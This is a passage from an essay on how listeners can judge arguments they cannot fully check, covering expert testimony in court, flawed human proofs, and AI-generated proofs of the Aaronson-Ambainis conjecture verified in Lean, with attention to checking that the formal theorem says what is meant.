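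A listener can restate the argument in their own words, mainly to check for overload they haven't noticed. Rozenblit and Keil's participants lowered their ratings of their own understanding when they had to write out how a zip or a can opener worked. Explaining can therefore expose ignorance, but it may not expose an error in the argument.

In 2019, two mathematicians, Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein, announced a proof of a conjecture that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had made with Andris Ambainis. Few people were better placed to check it than Aaronson. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, he reported working through all 19 pages, taking some standard facts on trust. He summarized the proof clearly in one paragraph and called it great. Less than two weeks later, another mathematician, Paata Ivanishvili, had found an apparently fatal flaw in one of its lemmas. People who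 can restate an argument should still allow for having missed something, unlike the overconfident receivers in the disclosure game, who trusted their own sums too much.

People who know they can't check everything benefit from asking which single step would overturn the conclusion if it failed. Suppose an argument needs twenty independent steps to hold, and nineteen are each 98% likely to do so while one is only 60% likely. The chance that they all hold is 41%. Confirming the weak step raises it to 68%, but confirming any other step raises it only to 42%. The support for this check is mathematical, and the check works only if someone knows where the weak step is. A dishonest speaker will point to a strong one, so asking a critic is better. If the speaker and the critic both say that any of the twenty steps could overturn the conclusion and neither knows which is weakest, the listener has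 at least learned that the argument is fragile.

Waiting gives confused listeners time to study and other people time to find errors that confident listeners missed. Anyone who waited a month before relying on the 2019 proof would have avoided the mistake. Weak evidence for waiting also comes from cases where AI systems changed people's political views. Most of the effect had gone five to ten months later, but people may have forgotten good reasons along with bad ones. Alexander, in a follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, suggests that people who can't answer a suspicious argument should leave the question unresolved for a while and ask whether they need an opinion at all. For example, nobody needs to be certain who shot Kennedy. Salespeople like deadlines partly because they prevent buyers from waiting.

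### Consulting an expert

Alexander also advises people to trust experts over their own judgement as a first approximation. This mostly helps listeners who know they haven't understood an argument, because those who think they have see no need to ask an expert. One remedy is to decide beforehand when to ask, for example by always getting independent advice before signing anything worth more than a month's pay.

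It is hard to find out what the experts think. Alexander cites a newspaper article that said only 36% of economists supported school vouchers, which suggested that most opposed them. In the survey behind the article, 19% opposed them and the rest were unsure or had not answered.

Courts have long relied on experts, and psychologists have tested how well this works. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court made judges responsible for keeping unreliable science out of trials. The justices expected that if some got through, cross-examination and opposing evidence would help jurors see its faults. The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera reviews three decades of research on these safeguards in *Making Science Clear in Court*, an article for the Association for Psychological Science.

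In one experiment, judges read about a proposed expert witness whose study was either sound or had a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. They were as willing to admit the flawed study as the sound one. Of the lawyers who read the same material, 95% said they would try to exclude the evidence, and the quality of the study made no difference to their answers. In several studies, jurors also missed these flaws.

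| Safeguard | Problem with the expert's evidence | Did it help jurors see the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-examination | No control group | Yes |
| Cross-examination | The study didn't measure what it claimed to | No |
| Cross-examination | Unreliable psychological test | No |
| Opposing expert, testimony only | Flawed research | No, jurors doubted both experts |
| Opposing expert with a visual demonstration | Flawed research | Yes |

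A missing control group may be the easiest fault to explain, since anybody can understand the question "compared with what?" Seeing that a test is unreliable takes more background knowledge.

An opposing expert who only testified made jurors more suspicious of evidence but no better at telling good evidence from bad. Someone could therefore discredit good evidence just by hiring an expert to disagree with it. The opposing expert who did help jurors tell the difference used a visual aid to show them how each flaw undermined the conclusion. This suggests that people who consult an expert about an argument should ask to be shown any bad step as well as told the verdict, although a single successful study is weak evidence.

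### Proofs that nobody has to follow

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Keller and Klein had tried to prove. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), a research system running a non-public Anthropic model had a complete proof on the third day of a run. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepted every step.

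In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he believed the proof was correct, though he had not yet understood it, because it had passed Lean's checks and human experts had gone through it and understood it. These were good reasons to believe it. Following the proof himself would not have guaranteed that it was correct, since in 2019 he had followed a proof that turned out to be wrong.

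To use Lean, someone writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language. A small core program then uses fixed rules to check that each step follows from the definitions, the accepted axioms and what has already been proved. A human reader may skim the dull parts of a proof, but the program checks every step in the same way, however long the proof is. People still have to trust the program and the axioms, but they can examine those once and use them for every proof.

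People also have to judge whether the formal theorem says what they mean. PSI explains the conjecture by comparing a polynomial to a dial wired to on-off switches. Each group of up to *d* switches adds a fixed amount to the reading, positive or negative, when all the switches in the group are on, and the reading always stays between 0 and 1. The influence of a switch is how much flipping it changes the reading on average, and *v* measures how much the reading varies across all settings. The conjecture is that some switch always has an influence of at least a fixed power of *v/d*, however many switches there are. Writing *c* for the power, *f* for the dial and *i* for the switch, we can compare it with a similar statement:

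- ∃c∀f∃i Influence(i, f) ≥ (v/d)^c
- ∀f∃c∃i Influence(i, f) ≥ (v/d)^c

The first statement is the conjecture, in which one power works for every dial. The second lets each dial have its own power and is almost worthless. For example, if *v/d* is 0.1 and the largest influence is one in a billion, choosing *c* = 9 makes the second statement true. The two differ by a quantifier shift, the mistake that critics find in Aquinas's Third Way. If someone had typed the second statement by accident, Lean would have accepted a correct proof of it, and only a person who knew what the conjecture was for could have noticed the error.

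The definitions need the same attention. In his 2019 post, Aaronson measured influence by the average size of the change in the reading, while PSI illustrates it with the average of the squared change. For a switch that moves the dial by 0.2 half the time and otherwise does nothing, the first gives 0.1 and the second 0.02. The difference is harmless here, but somebody has to work through the math to know that. Since no change is larger than 1, the average size always lies between the average square and its square root, so a fixed power of *v/d* under one definition gives a fixed power under the other. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports that the physicist Phiala Shanahan studied the formal version of PSI's proof.

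The statement of a theorem is usually much shorter than its proof. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) describes how the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading them at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days. But a mathematician needs to read only the theorem and the definitions it uses to know what the proof establishes. A mathematician can also test the theorem and definitions as a listener can test an argument, such as by trying small examples.

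Computers can now check some proofs before anyone has understood them. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that the proof had passed Lean's checks although apparently no human had yet understood it. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Mathematicians can know that the steps hold without following them, though they may want to understand the proof for other reasons.

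Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't prevent people from misreading the theorem. Aaronson complains that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told his 137,000 followers on X that the new result had killed the dream of "quantum supremacy", the hope that quantum computers can far outperform ordinary ones. The theorem rules out one kind of advantage, on yes-or-no questions about random inputs, and Aaronson and Ambainis already believed that this kind did not exist. It doesn't affect the quantum method for factoring large numbers, which exploits a repeating pattern in its input.

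Most arguments that people have to judge depend on facts that no proof checker can supply. Lean could confirm that if Bankman earns 20% a year and pays it all out, his investors will have 144% of their money after two years, but somebody would still have to look at his accounts to see whether he earns 20%.
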